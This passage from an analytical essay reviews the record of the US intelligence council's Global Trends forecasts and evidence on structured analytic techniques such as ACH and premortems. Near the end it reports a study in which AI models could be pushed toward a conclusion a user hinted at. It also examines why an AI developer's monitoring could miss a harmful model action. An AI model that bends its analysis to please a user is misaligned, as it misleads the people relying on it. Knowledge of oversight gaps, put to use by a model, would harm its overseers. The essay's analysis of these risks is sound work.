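Work on the futures in the 2000 edition began in September and October 1999 with two workshops, which the council held with the State Department's intelligence bureau and a CIA group called the Global Futures Project. Several dozen specialists took part. (Paul Frandano, who would help run the Red Cell two years later, led one of the intelligence centers that contributed to the report.)

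At the first workshop, participants identified the drivers as demography, natural resources, science and technology, the global economy, governance, social and cultural identity, and conflict. At the second, they combined these in different ways to produce four scenarios for the world up to 2015. The council printed the inputs as a grid, with a row for each driver or pair of drivers and a column for each scenario, so readers can see how the participants built each one.

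In the future called Post-Polar World, the world gains a billion people, as it does in all four futures, and the growth destabilizes countries such as Indonesia. The grid's entries for resources and the economy only refer back to another future, Regional Competition. Post-Polar World differs from the other futures in governance and conflict. The United States concentrates on its own hemisphere and does less in Europe and Asia, China pushes for regional dominance, and Japan rearms.

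The finished text, a single long paragraph, turns these entries into a sequence of events. The American economy slows and then stagnates. The United States withdraws its troops from Europe, and crises in Colombia, Cuba, Mexico and Panama occupy it. North and South Korea move toward unification, so American troops also begin to leave Korea and Japan. Old rivalries revive among the Asian powers, some of which have covert weapons programs. At the end, China orders Japan to dismantle its nuclear program, and Japan asks the United States for help as a major war looms. The council did not give a probability for this future or a date for any step.

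It then looked for what the four scenarios had in common. American influence declines in all of them, and badly governed countries with growing populations and scarce resources fail to benefit from globalization. Shared conclusions like these may be the method's most useful product because they don't require guessing which future will arrive, but their reliability depends on which futures are included. None of the four scenarios, which the council published in December 2000, has the United States fighting long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In Pernicious Globalization, terrorism against targets linked to the United States increases, and rich countries disengage from poor ones as a result. After September 11, the United States instead became more involved in poor countries.

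All of this was in an appendix. The main text described the developments the council thought most likely, mostly in flat statements about what "will" happen. A one-page box listed possible discontinuities, including an international terrorist coalition with access to weapons of mass destruction and a new epidemic on the scale of HIV/AIDS.

### The record, item by item

Set against events, ten entries from the editions of 1997, 2000 and 2008 make a mixed record.

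| Edition | What the council wrote | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 edition | Income per person will grow by over 2 percent a year to 2010, and East Asia's growth will continue | Asian financial crisis of 1997–98; global crisis of 2008 | Missed both crises |
| 1997 edition | Saddam Hussein will be gone by 2010 | An American-led invasion removed him in 2003 | Right, with no hint of how |
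| 1997 edition | North Korea will be transformed within 15 years, ending military tension on the peninsula | North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006 | Wrong |
| 2000 edition | World population will be 7.2 billion in 2015; South Africa's will fall to 38.7 million | About 7.4 billion; about 55 million | Close for the world, badly wrong for South Africa |
| 2000 edition | The world will meet its energy needs without substantial real price increases | Oil passed $140 a barrel in 2008 | Wrong |
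| 2000 edition | Iraq "could" test an intercontinental missile and develop a nuclear weapon before 2015 | It did neither | Impossible to score |
| 2000 edition | By 2005 North Korea "could" be fielding a small number of long-range Taepo Dong-2 missiles | It had not deployed the missile by 2014 | Did not happen |
| 2008 edition | China will have the second-largest economy by 2025 if trends persist | China passed Japan in 2010 | Right direction, far too slow |
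| 2008 edition | Oil production outside OPEC will not keep pace with demand | Shale drilling made the United States the largest crude producer by 2018 | Largely wrong |
| 2008 edition | A new respiratory disease could cause a pandemic by 2025, probably starting somewhere like China or Southeast Asia | Covid-19 | Close, except for the number of deaths |

The forecast in the first row is worse than it looks, because an average growth rate over 13 years can turn out about right even if the period includes a crash. Readers could not tell from the number alone that one might come. The council reissued the 1997 edition that November, when a currency crisis had already spread from Thailand to Indonesia, and wrote that the year's economic trends supported its judgments. In the 2000 edition it admitted that it had not foreseen the crisis. It also did not foresee the much larger crisis of 2008, which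 fell within the period it was describing.

The 2000 edition did better on this subject. The council expected financial crises to recur and explained that deregulated markets would sometimes overshoot and then reverse. It listed a long American downturn among the things that could slow growth, but thought the trade deficit might cause foreigners to lose confidence. The 2008 crisis began with mortgages and banks. The 2008 edition came out that November, when the crisis was front-page news, and the council correctly judged that active government policy would probably prevent an extended depression.

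The council's statements about Iraq in 2000 show how hard it is to fault a forecaster who writes only that something "could" happen. The council wrote that "under some scenarios" Iraq could test a missile able to reach the United States. None of the four futures in the appendix describes such a test, so a reader could not tell which scenarios it meant or how likely they were. It sensibly added that Iraq's progress would depend partly on how well the UN Security Council could obstruct it. But a policymaker would have learned little about whether to worry about Iraq in particular.

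Even the 2008 edition's statement about China is inconsistent. In the summary, the council projects that China will have the world's second-largest economy by 2025. In the first chapter, it writes that China and India will probably overtake every economy except those of the United States and Japan, which leaves China behind Japan. A few lines later, it cites projections that put both countries ahead of Japan. China reached second place two years after publication. The council was right about the direction in all three passages, but a planner who relied on them would have expected China's rise to take much longer.

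Another weakness, which shows in the entries on energy and population, is that the analysts seem to have expected the conditions of the year they were writing in to continue. In 2000, the council thought oil supplies were ample. In 2008, after several years of rising prices and just before shale drilling took off, it saw scarcity as a driving force in world politics. The council also expected South Africa's population to fall because of AIDS, and had said it could have fairly high confidence in its demographic projections, but HIV treatment then became much cheaper and more widely available.

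The pandemic passage is the best of the ten. In a one-page box in 2008, the council described a new, highly transmissible respiratory illness with no adequate countermeasures. It thought bird flu was a likely candidate and named the SARS coronavirus as another. In the scenario, weak health monitoring delays the discovery of the disease, travelers without symptoms carry it abroad despite restrictions, and new waves arrive every few months. Much of this happened in 2020, but in the box's worst case tens of millions of Americans die. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and companies had vaccines within a year.

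The idea wasn't new in 2008. SARS had spread in 2003, the American government had published a strategy for pandemic influenza in 2005, and the council mentioned work on vaccines in a footnote. In the box, the council added a clear account of how such an outbreak would unfold, but did not say how likely one was. Like the officials who had imagined a suicide hijacking before 2001, the council described the danger well, but someone else still had to prepare for it.

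### What the editions said about AI

The council was slower still to see the importance of AI. The technology section of the 2000 edition covers information technology, biotechnology, new materials and nanotechnology, but does not name AI. A table of promising technologies in the 2008 edition includes service robots for homes and hospitals, and lists the uncertain progress of AI among the obstacles to them. The council also expected armies to make more use of AI and robotics. By 2021 it expected advances in AI to be transformative and warned about job displacement from new technology, according to Inside Defense's *New intel report sees 'global trends' impacting potential conflicts*.

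As of 2026, the military passage has held up well, but the one on robots has the order wrong. AI's largest effects so far have been on programming, research and other desk work, which doesn't require a robot, whereas the council expected robots to disrupt unskilled labor once AI was good enough to run them. The council conceded in 2008, in a box on past forecasting errors, that it had often underestimated technology, but still concluded that rivalries between states had mattered more over the previous century.

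### The review of the first four editions

Before starting on the 2012 edition of Global Trends, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic study of the four editions it had already published. The council's summary, *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, quotes the reviewers, who thought the council had foreseen the direction of the main changes ("China up, Russia down") but had tended to underestimate their speed. China's power, in particular, had kept growing faster than expected.

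The reviewers also wanted more on crises and discontinuities, and observed that even the word "trends" in the title suggests continuity. They noted that the council had started putting much more emphasis on shocks in 2008. They found that earlier editions took the central role of the United States for granted and left it unclear how much power would pass from states to other actors. They asked for more attention to ideology and to second- and third-order consequences, and suggested war games to explore how governments might react to one another at a turning point.

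This verdict fits the table, but it came early. When the reviewers were writing, the first edition's target year, 2010, had at most just passed, and those of the other editions, 2015, 2020 and 2025, were still ahead. "Russia down" also looks less certain now than it did then. In 2000 the council wrote that Russia would be unable to project significant military power with conventional forces. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and sent its air force to Syria in 2015.

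The council's views could also change quickly. In its 2008 edition, the council compared its new outlook with the one from 2004, which had projected continued American dominance and enough oil in the ground to meet demand. By 2008 it expected several centers of power and a struggle over energy. Some of that change was learning, and some probably reflected the Iraq war and the price of oil. Such a large revision after four years is a reason to be careful with a 15-year outlook.

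### Why scenarios are hard to score

The Global Trends futures can't be scored with the Brier score, the usual measure of how good probability forecasts were. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Neither result makes that single forecast right or wrong, but a lower average over many forecasts means the probabilities were better. The Global Trends futures have no probabilities, and few of their events have dates, so there is no set day on which to check whether they happened. In the National Intelligence Council's *Scenario 3*, the 2021 future called Competitive Coexistence, the only date given for a turning point in the economic recovery is "by the late 2020s."

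Without such details, the grade depends on who is marking. At the end of 2014, the journalist Kedar Pavgi reviewed the 2000 edition in *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*. He quoted the council's statement that if the Taiwan issue were peacefully resolved, China's interest in protecting the sea lanes for Gulf oil might come to match America's. The issue was still unresolved, but Pavgi noted that two Chinese ships had docked in Iran. He also compared the council's picture of Russia as a declining power with the falling ruble, though Russia had taken Crimea that year. A stricter marker would have left the China passage unscored and might have called the Russia passage a miss.

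A probability does not help much if the event is vaguely defined. In 2000 the council gave better than even odds of "episodes of military confrontation and conflict" in East Asia over the next 15 years. That might include an exchange of fire between two patrol boats, or it might mean only a war.

Splitting a scenario into smaller statements solves part of the problem. BRICs' Bust-Up, from the 2008 edition, is a good candidate because it is a dated letter. Brazil's foreign minister writes to a former Brazilian president on February 1, 2021. China has grown anxious about its oil supply. India tries to stop a Chinese ship believed to be carrying missiles to Iran, the Chinese attack two Indian warships near the Gulf of Oman, and American forces disable the Chinese ships. Brazil then brings the sides together for talks.

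Each statement needs a deadline, a definition and a source that will settle whether it came true. In the letter, oil is over $300 a barrel. A checkable version would be that Brent crude, the international benchmark, closes above $300 on at least one day before February 1, 2021.

| Statement, to be true by February 1, 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The United States has reduced its forces in the Middle East after the Iraq war | Yes, though some troops returned to Iraq in 2014 |
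| The United States has imposed new economic sanctions on Iran | Yes |
| Iran has threatened to disrupt oil traffic through the Gulf | Yes |
| China has naval basing rights in Pakistan | Neither government has acknowledged any |
| Solar and wind power have failed to take off despite heavy investment | No |
| Chinese and Russian forces have clashed in Russia's Far East | No |
| The Chinese navy has attacked Indian warships | No |
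| Brent crude has closed above $300 a barrel | No; it was below $60 on the date of the letter |

The council did well on the background and badly on the events that make up the story. This matters to anyone who wants to draw indicators from a scenario, and the council hoped readers would learn to recognize "signposts." An analyst who had chosen the first three statements as warning signs of a naval war would have seen all three come true, but the war did not happen.

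In June 2020, however, Chinese and Indian soldiers did fight with fists and clubs in the Galwan Valley in the Himalayas, and at least 20 Indians died. The fight was over a disputed land border and had nothing to do with oil, but a generous reader could call the scenario a near miss, since rising powers did fight within months of the date on the letter. If the statements had been written down in advance, nobody would have to argue afterward about whether the scenario had come true.

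Someone writing in 2008 could have put a probability next to each line. The eight lines would not be independent tests, because oil at $300 depends largely on the war. The whole letter can't be more likely than its least likely statement, although experiments show that added detail can make a story seem more probable. Some later scenarios make it easier to assign probabilities. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about advanced AI, gives dates for most of its events.

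### The reply that scenarios are for preparation

People who worked on Global Trends would say that this kind of scoring misses the purpose. David Gordon, one of the main writers of the 2000 edition, told Pavgi that it explored likely and potential changes and was never a set of predictions. In 2008 the chairman of the National Intelligence Council presented that year's edition as a way of "opening our minds to developments we might otherwise miss." That is one of the first things to ask of any method for making imagination routine.

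The reply is fair for the four scenarios. The council wrote in 2008 that none of them was inevitable "or even necessarily likely," and readers who treat the Indian Ocean battle as a failed prediction have ignored that sentence. The reply is less convincing for the rest of the report, because the report opens with a table of "relative certainties" and much of its text states what will happen by 2025. The council can't fairly present those passages as its best judgment and then, when they turn out wrong, describe the whole report as an aid to thinking.

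The claim that the scenarios prepare readers could also be tested. Researchers could ask officials who had worked through a scenario and officials who had not to plan for a related crisis, then compare the plans. More simply, the council could have asked agencies a year later what they had changed. It seems to have relied on anecdotes, and it called them that in 2008 when it wrote that the project had influenced people outside the government. Intelligence officials did use the 2008 edition as one of the foundations for a 2009 review of their missions, but that doesn't show that readers were better prepared for anything that followed.

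### How the 2025 edition ended

By 2021 the Strategic Futures Group, a unit within the council, was writing the reports. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she was closing the group as part of a plan to cut her office by nearly half. Her staff had reviewed the draft of the 2025 edition, which never came out.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave her reasons in its *Fact Sheet*, a summary of the plan. It accused the group of neglecting its purpose and alleged that members of a "deep state" had used the group to push a partisan agenda. It also said the draft broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda contrary to all of the president's national security priorities, but it did not specify the standards or quote any of the draft. The office estimated savings for four other units it was cutting back or closing,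 but not for this one.

Former officials offered another explanation. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, they told the New York Times that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the reports had ever served a political agenda. In The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar argued that hardly anything else the agencies produce is so far removed from current policy debates, and noted that the reports identify problems and leave the solutions to others. Pillar is not neutral, since he was the council's officer for the Near East and South Asia when it wrote the 2000 edition.

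Outsiders can't settle whether the draft was biased without seeing it. Analysts can let their politics shape a long-range report, and looser standards for scenarios make that easier. But it is strange to fault analysts for a draft that ran counter to the president's priorities when their job was to look past those priorities. A forecast of serious damage from climate change would conflict with this administration's policy even if the analysis behind it were flawless.

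The series lasted 28 years under presidents of both parties and ended because one director decided to end it. The 2004 law that requires alternative analysis did not protect it, because the law does not require agencies to keep any particular unit. The timing of the reports also made them vulnerable. The council wanted each edition to reach policymakers early in a presidential term, so the staff had to do much of the work under the previous administration. Whenever the White House changed parties, the new officials received a report that analysts had prepared while their opponents were in power.

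The same schedule makes the project hard to revive. A president who wanted a new edition at the start of a term would have no draft, and would first have to hire a staff and rebuild the project's network of outside experts.

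## Structured analytic techniques and the evidence on their value

Intelligence agencies teach dozens of structured analytic techniques (SATs), step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less biased. They are much smaller exercises than Global Trends, suited to an analyst who has to finish a paper this month. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, and others promoted the early techniques as optional aids. After September 11 and the mistaken judgments about Iraq, the agencies made them a standard part of training.

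*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a report from the research institute RAND, found that U.S. intelligence agencies had done little to test whether the techniques work. A technique could help analysts notice possibilities they would have missed, or judge more accurately which possibility is true. There is some evidence for the first benefit and very little for the second.

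### How four of the techniques work

A 2009 US government guide sorts the techniques into three families. Diagnostic techniques lay out the assumptions and logic behind a judgment. Analysts use contrarian techniques, such as devil's advocacy, to attack the current view. Imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming and alternative futures, are meant to generate new ideas.

A key assumptions check is a diagnostic technique in which analysts take a judgment that most of their colleagues accept and write down what has to be true for it to hold. For each assumption, they list the evidence on both sides and the information they lack. They also consider what would follow if the assumption were wrong and whether it used to be true but no longer is. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper in which analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. In an appendix, the analysts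 gave their confidence in each assumption, noted who disagreed and said how much the conclusion depended on it. A check like this might have led the FAA's analysts to question their premise that al Qaeda hijackers would want to negotiate.

The psychologist Gary Klein proposed holding a premortem when an organization has nearly decided on a plan but has not committed to it. The leader gathers people who know the plan and asks them to imagine that a year has passed, that the organization carried out the plan as written, and that the result was a disaster. In the version described in *The Premortem*, each person then spends five to ten minutes writing a brief history of the disaster. The group compares the histories and looks for weaknesses to fix. Because everyone is asked to explain a failure, people can suggest one without seeming disloyal.

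What-if analysis, a contrarian technique, applies the same method to events in the outside world. Analysts suppose that something has already happened and work out how it came about. In a National Intelligence Council paper that Artner and colleagues reviewed, analysts from several agencies did this for an unwelcome event. They considered what could trigger it or affect its timing, and who might carry it out, against which targets and by what methods. As is usual with this technique, they did not estimate how likely the event was, so readers of such a paper get a detailed warning without help in deciding how much to worry.

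The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the most elaborate of the four, and researchers have tested it more than any other structured technique. Heuer developed it at the CIA in the 1970s. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, list its eight steps:

1. Identify all the plausible hypotheses. More than about seven become unmanageable.
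2. List the evidence, including anything one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, and reconsider the hypotheses.
5. Draw a tentative conclusion, favoring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
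6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that may be wrong or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future developments that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

The last step produces a list of indicators, which is what the Counterterrorist Center never drew up for aircraft. The fifth step is the controversial one. In a common version, analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, show what this can lead to:

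| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| ACH score (negative ratings only) | −2 | −1 |

Four of the five items strongly support A, and hardly anything supports B. But B wins because its score is closer to zero.

Heuer's reason was that people tend to collect evidence that fits their favorite explanation, though much of it would fit other explanations equally well. That is a good reason to look hard at contrary evidence, but not to ignore the rest. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and the first four items are independent and each twice as likely under A as under B. Together they make A 16 times as likely as B. The fifth item would have to be more than 16 times as likely under B as under A to reverse that. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies Karl Popper's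 point that one black swan refutes "all swans are white." A single piece of evidence rarely refutes a claim like "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon."

Analysts who read the evidence the same way can still reach different conclusions, because the scores also depend on how freely each analyst uses the −2 rating. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three other items count more heavily against B. All of them give A a score of −5. The first rates each of B's three items −2, for a total of −6, and so prefers A. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once and gets a tie. The third reserves −2 for near-certain refutation, rates each item −1, and prefers B with a score of −3.

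### The trial with 50 British analysts

These objections are theoretical, and a method with a crude scoring rule could still help people in practice. Mandel and colleagues tested this on 50 intelligence analysts in Britain, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly chose half to be trained in ACH and use it on a problem. The other half worked however they liked and got the training afterward.

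The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. They also had twelve clues. One was that the man was under 40, as were 90 percent of the Conda but only 10 percent of the Acanda. The researchers could calculate the right answer from these numbers using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the clues are independent within each tribe, the chances are 8 percent for Acanda, 15 for Bango, 46 for Conda and 31 for Dengo.

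The control group's probabilities were off by an average of 0.21 (21 percentage points) and the ACH group's by 0.26, compared with 0.33 for numbers picked at random. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from ACH being 0.02 better to its being 0.11 worse, which makes a large benefit on this sort of problem very unlikely but does not prove that the method does harm. ACH also did not help analysts put the four tribes in the right order.

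Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, an instance of the unpacking effect. The average total was 154 percent in the control group and 177 percent in the ACH group.

ACH did help analysts judge how useful each clue was. The researchers asked them to rate the clues and compared the ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group. But analysts who rated the clues well were hardly any more accurate about the tribes in the ACH group, although they were in the control group. It looks as though going through the matrix row by row taught people which evidence mattered, and then the scoring rule gave them a poor way to combine it. Mandel and colleagues offer a similar explanation but call it speculative.

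The method also has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with. In this problem, an analyst who weighed all twelve clues perfectly but ignored the sizes of the tribes would rank Acanda as the most likely, at about 36 percent, when it is actually the least likely of the four.

However, the analysts did not follow the method very closely. Dhami and her colleagues (2019) studied worksheets from the same trial and found that most of the ACH group also weighed supporting evidence, against the instructions, while 80 percent of the control group drew a similar matrix unprompted. The two groups therefore worked more alike than the trial's design suggests. This makes the trial a weak test of Heuer's procedure as written, but a fairer test of what an agency gets from training analysts in ACH, which is what a training manager needs to know.

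### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues then tried to improve the same judgments with arithmetic, after the analysts had finished. First they adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100 percent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120, so each drops by five points. This cut the analysts' average error from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35 percent. They then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61 percent below the original.

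Part of the 61 percent reduction in error comes from how bad the original answers were. Giving each tribe 25 percent would have produced an error of about 0.13, lower than the typical analyst's even after the first correction. Averaging random answers also reduced their error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did, because averaging pulls everything toward 25 percent. The analysts' combined judgment had about a third less error than simply answering 25 percent for every tribe. Averaging more analysts also steadily improved the order in which they ranked the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts' answers did contain real information. Averaging three analysts achieved most of the reduction in error.

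An agency could adopt this cheaply, and evidence from outside the laboratory supports it. Mandel and colleagues cite a study of a classified prediction market in which American analysts bet on questions like those in their regular work. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those the agencies produced by their usual methods. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose using forecasting methods alongside the structured techniques rather than in place of them.

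The two approaches have different uses. Statistical correction applies to hypotheses that someone has already listed. If the man had come from a fifth tribe that nobody had thought of, averaging would have brought the analysts' estimates closer together, but all four tribes on their list would still have been wrong.

### Other trials of ACH

Two older studies gave some support to ACH and similar techniques. In 2000 Robert Folker tested structured hypothesis testing on analysts at military intelligence centers. According to Artner and colleagues, it markedly improved their accuracy in one of two experiments but had little effect in the other. In 2004 researchers at the MITRE Corporation, which runs research centers for the American government, tested whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. It did, but only for participants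 with no professional background in intelligence. The researchers measured bias, not accuracy, and every participant worked alone.

The later trials are mostly negative. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence of doubtful reliability, which made their study closer to real analysis. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an entry in an online library of reasoning methods, reports that the study's 227 participants judged probabilities no more coherently with ACH than without it. The library's editors rejected the method after reviewing the trials.

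Lawyers and forensic psychologists are also interested in ACH because they too have to choose between explanations of ambiguous evidence. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case and a list of questions they could ask. Some had learned about ACH, and others had received general information about bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could have cleared the suspect, so ACH had little bias to remove. In a 2025 experiment by Jana Otzipka with 222 law students, also summarized by Product on Purpose, those who used ACH became more confident in their assessments of the suspect's guilt, whichever way they leaned, but no less biased. This is worrying because readers of an intelligence paper usually can't check the analyst's judgment and have to rely on the stated confidence.

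Otzipka and Volbert published the most recent trial in April 2026. They recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how German courts assess the credibility of witnesses. Each played an expert witness hired by the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court in an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse. Experts tend to lean toward whoever hired them, and the researchers tested whether ACH would reduce this.

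The researchers found that participants leaned somewhat toward the side they worked for, though this did not show up clearly in the credibility ratings. Those working for the defense picked out more evidence against the child's statement than those working for the alleged victim's side. ACH made no significant difference. The gap was slightly wider among those who used it, although that could easily be chance. German courts already require experts to consider alternative explanations and try to rule them out, and the researchers reminded the control group of this. The study therefore tested whether the matrix adds anything to that rule. It could not measure accuracy because the case had no right answer.

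In several of these trials, the people without ACH were already fairly balanced. This makes the negative results slightly weaker evidence against ACH, since no method can remove a bias that isn't there, but it also weakens the main argument for teaching it. In a 2024 study by Mandeep Dhami and four colleagues, most of a group of Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias to begin with. In another experiment in that study, the standard matrix did not reduce the bias, but a version with hypotheses down the left and evidence across the top did. If other researchers can repeat this result, agencies could improve ACH by changing the layout of the matrix.

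### Evidence that techniques widen the range of ideas

None of those trials tested whether analysts think of more hypotheses, because the researchers usually supplied the list. Artner and colleagues came closer in a pilot review of 63 real intelligence papers: 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, 14 National Intelligence Council products from the same month, and 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four topics. Structured techniques appeared in 18 of the 63.

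Papers that did not use the techniques tended to present a consensus view and assume that current trends would continue. Papers that used them covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. They also separated assumptions from judgments somewhat better, and readers need that distinction to tell evidence from speculation.

However, ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, a technique that requires discussing more than one outcome. The review doesn't show whether any of those outcomes were new to the reader or worth considering. The reviewers knew which papers used a technique and relied on their own judgment of quality. They couldn't always tell when an analyst had used a technique without mentioning it. Analysts may also have chosen techniques for topics that were already uncertain. The reviewers did not look at accuracy, and they warned that the sample was too small and unrepresentative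 for general conclusions. They found weaknesses even on breadth, as most of the scenario papers in the 2013 group did not explain where the scenarios came from or list concrete signs that would show one was coming true.

The premortem has better evidence of this kind, since researchers have run experiments on it. Harvard Business Review's *Performing a Project Premortem* mentions research from 1989 in which imagining that an event had already occurred improved people's ability to identify reasons for it by 30 percent. Product on Purpose points out that this figure refers to the number of reasons people came up with, and that there is no strong evidence that premortems make projects more likely to succeed. People often repeat the figure as if it applied to decisions.

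In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to a summary in *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. After they proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Planners often are, but nobody carried out this plan, so the experiment can't show whether the students' judgments became more accurate.

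Later studies have tested the premortem in more realistic settings. *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the method, studied 52 Army cadets who worked in teams on six field exercises under time pressure, half with a premortem and half with a standard military review of the plan. It supports the idea that a premortem can reduce overconfidence and bring out more reasons a plan might fail. Gandhi (2021) ran four studies with more than 2,300 people in total, on tasks such as predicting basketball results and meeting health goals, and urged caution about the method's side effects. Veinott (2020) noted that there were still few controlled experiments on ways of evaluating plans.

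Reviewers of the wider research have also found support for brainstorming, even where they disagree about ACH. One review, drawing on a sample of more than 2,000 studies, found that people are less creative when they work together face-to-face. A team could avoid this by having everyone write down ideas alone before the group discusses them, as in a premortem. Most research on brainstorming measures the number and originality of ideas, so it too is evidence about breadth.

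### Techniques in the hands of AI models

Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts found structured techniques too time-consuming. An AI model can fill in a matrix in seconds, which would remove this complaint, the most common one, but the model's analysis wouldn't necessarily be better.

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested 15 AI models on 988 cases from fields such as accident investigation, finance and biology. They took real reports, removed the conclusions and asked each model for explanations worth investigating. Each model answered once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH and structured brainstorming, which it could choose from and combine. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs on qualities such as their fit with the facts and, in three of the six fields, the range of explanations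 they covered. Its rankings closely matched those of human experts.

The techniques helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K2.5, the weakest of the 15, gained 88 rating points, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60. Without the techniques, the best and worst models were about 365 points apart. Across all 15, a model's strength had almost no relation to how much it benefited. One problem the researchers noticed was "candidate compression," which seems to mean that the list of possible explanations shrank as the model worked through the steps. If so, a technique for considering more possibilities sometimes had the opposite effect.

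Another weakness of AI assistance, which matters for ACH in particular, is that models can be pushed toward a conclusion. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), a test of 14 leading models, found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push toward a different one. An analyst who hints at the answer a manager wants may get a complete matrix that supports it. A sensible check is to run the analysis at least twice, with hints in opposite directions, and see whether the ratings change.

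Both studies tested models working alone. Agencies will probably use the models to help human analysts, but there seems to be no published trial that compares analysts using structured techniques with and without AI help.

### What defenders of the techniques say

Defenders of structured techniques think most of these experiments measure the wrong thing. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson emphasizes that the techniques make analysts spell out their reasoning and examine other explanations systematically. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence officers to football scouts, who help the coach beat the other team without having to predict the score. On this view, a policymaker who has seen three possible outcomes is better prepared even if the analyst ranked them badly.

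This is a fair defense of brainstorming, premortems and what-if analysis, which don't produce a ranking, but a weaker one of ACH. Heuer designed ACH to find the most likely hypothesis, and the 2009 guide recommends it as "highly effective" for large amounts of data, without citing any evidence. The matrix does have some value as a record that a colleague can inspect and challenge, but an analyst could keep it for that purpose and drop the scoring rule.

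Their other reply is that laboratory tasks differ from real analysis. Real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages, nobody hands the analyst a complete list of hypotheses, and people usually work in groups. Mandel and colleagues agree that their task was unrealistic but see no reason why ACH should help with harder problems if it doesn't help with easy ones. I would not go quite that far, because a matrix may be most useful when there is too much material to remember, and twelve clues on a page are manageable without one. Still, the agencies have taught the method for decades and could have tested it on realistic problems. Structured techniques take time, and if ACH makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate, it may also mislead their readers. Yet Mandel and Dhami met many officials who thought there was "nothing to lose" by using these techniques.

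### A key assumptions check on an AI developer's claim

The assumptions check has less evidence behind it than the premortem, but it is cheap, and it suits claims that people repeat without examining them. Take the claim that a developer of advanced AI would notice a serious failure in one of its models in time to prevent major harm. At least four things have to be true:

| Assumption | A reason to doubt it | If it is false |
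|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves a trace in records the developer keeps | Some customers run models on their own computers | The developer hears about it from victims or the press |
| Someone examines the trace soon enough | Staff can read only a small share of what the models do | The evidence sits unread |
| That person recognizes it as a failure | A harmful step can look like ordinary work | Staff dismiss the warning |
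| The developer can stop the model before the harm is done | Software works faster than a chain of managers | The developer watches it happen |

The next step is to ask whether an assumption used to be true. The second assumption was safer when a person read nearly every answer a chatbot gave than it is when models work unattended for hours, so evidence from the earlier period shouldn't count for much.

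Rough numbers can help here, although the technique does not call for them. If the developer is 90 percent sure of each assumption, given that the ones above it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 66 percent, much lower than "we would notice" suggests. These figures are invented, and a critic could lower the result by listing more assumptions, so they are useful mainly for showing which assumption deserves the most attention.

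The developer might end up with a narrower claim that someone can check, for instance that its staff would detect within two days any failure that its monitoring software flags on the company's servers. To test the second and third assumptions, managers could plant a harmless imitation of a failure in the company's records and time how long it takes anyone to report it.

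## How detailed scenarios change judgments of probability

In a premortem or a what-if analysis, people suppose that something has happened and then explain how it came about. Working out how an event could happen tends to make it seem more likely, even to someone who has learned nothing new about the world. So an analyst who writes a vivid scenario may bring up a possibility that everyone else had missed, but also make readers' estimates of its probability less accurate.

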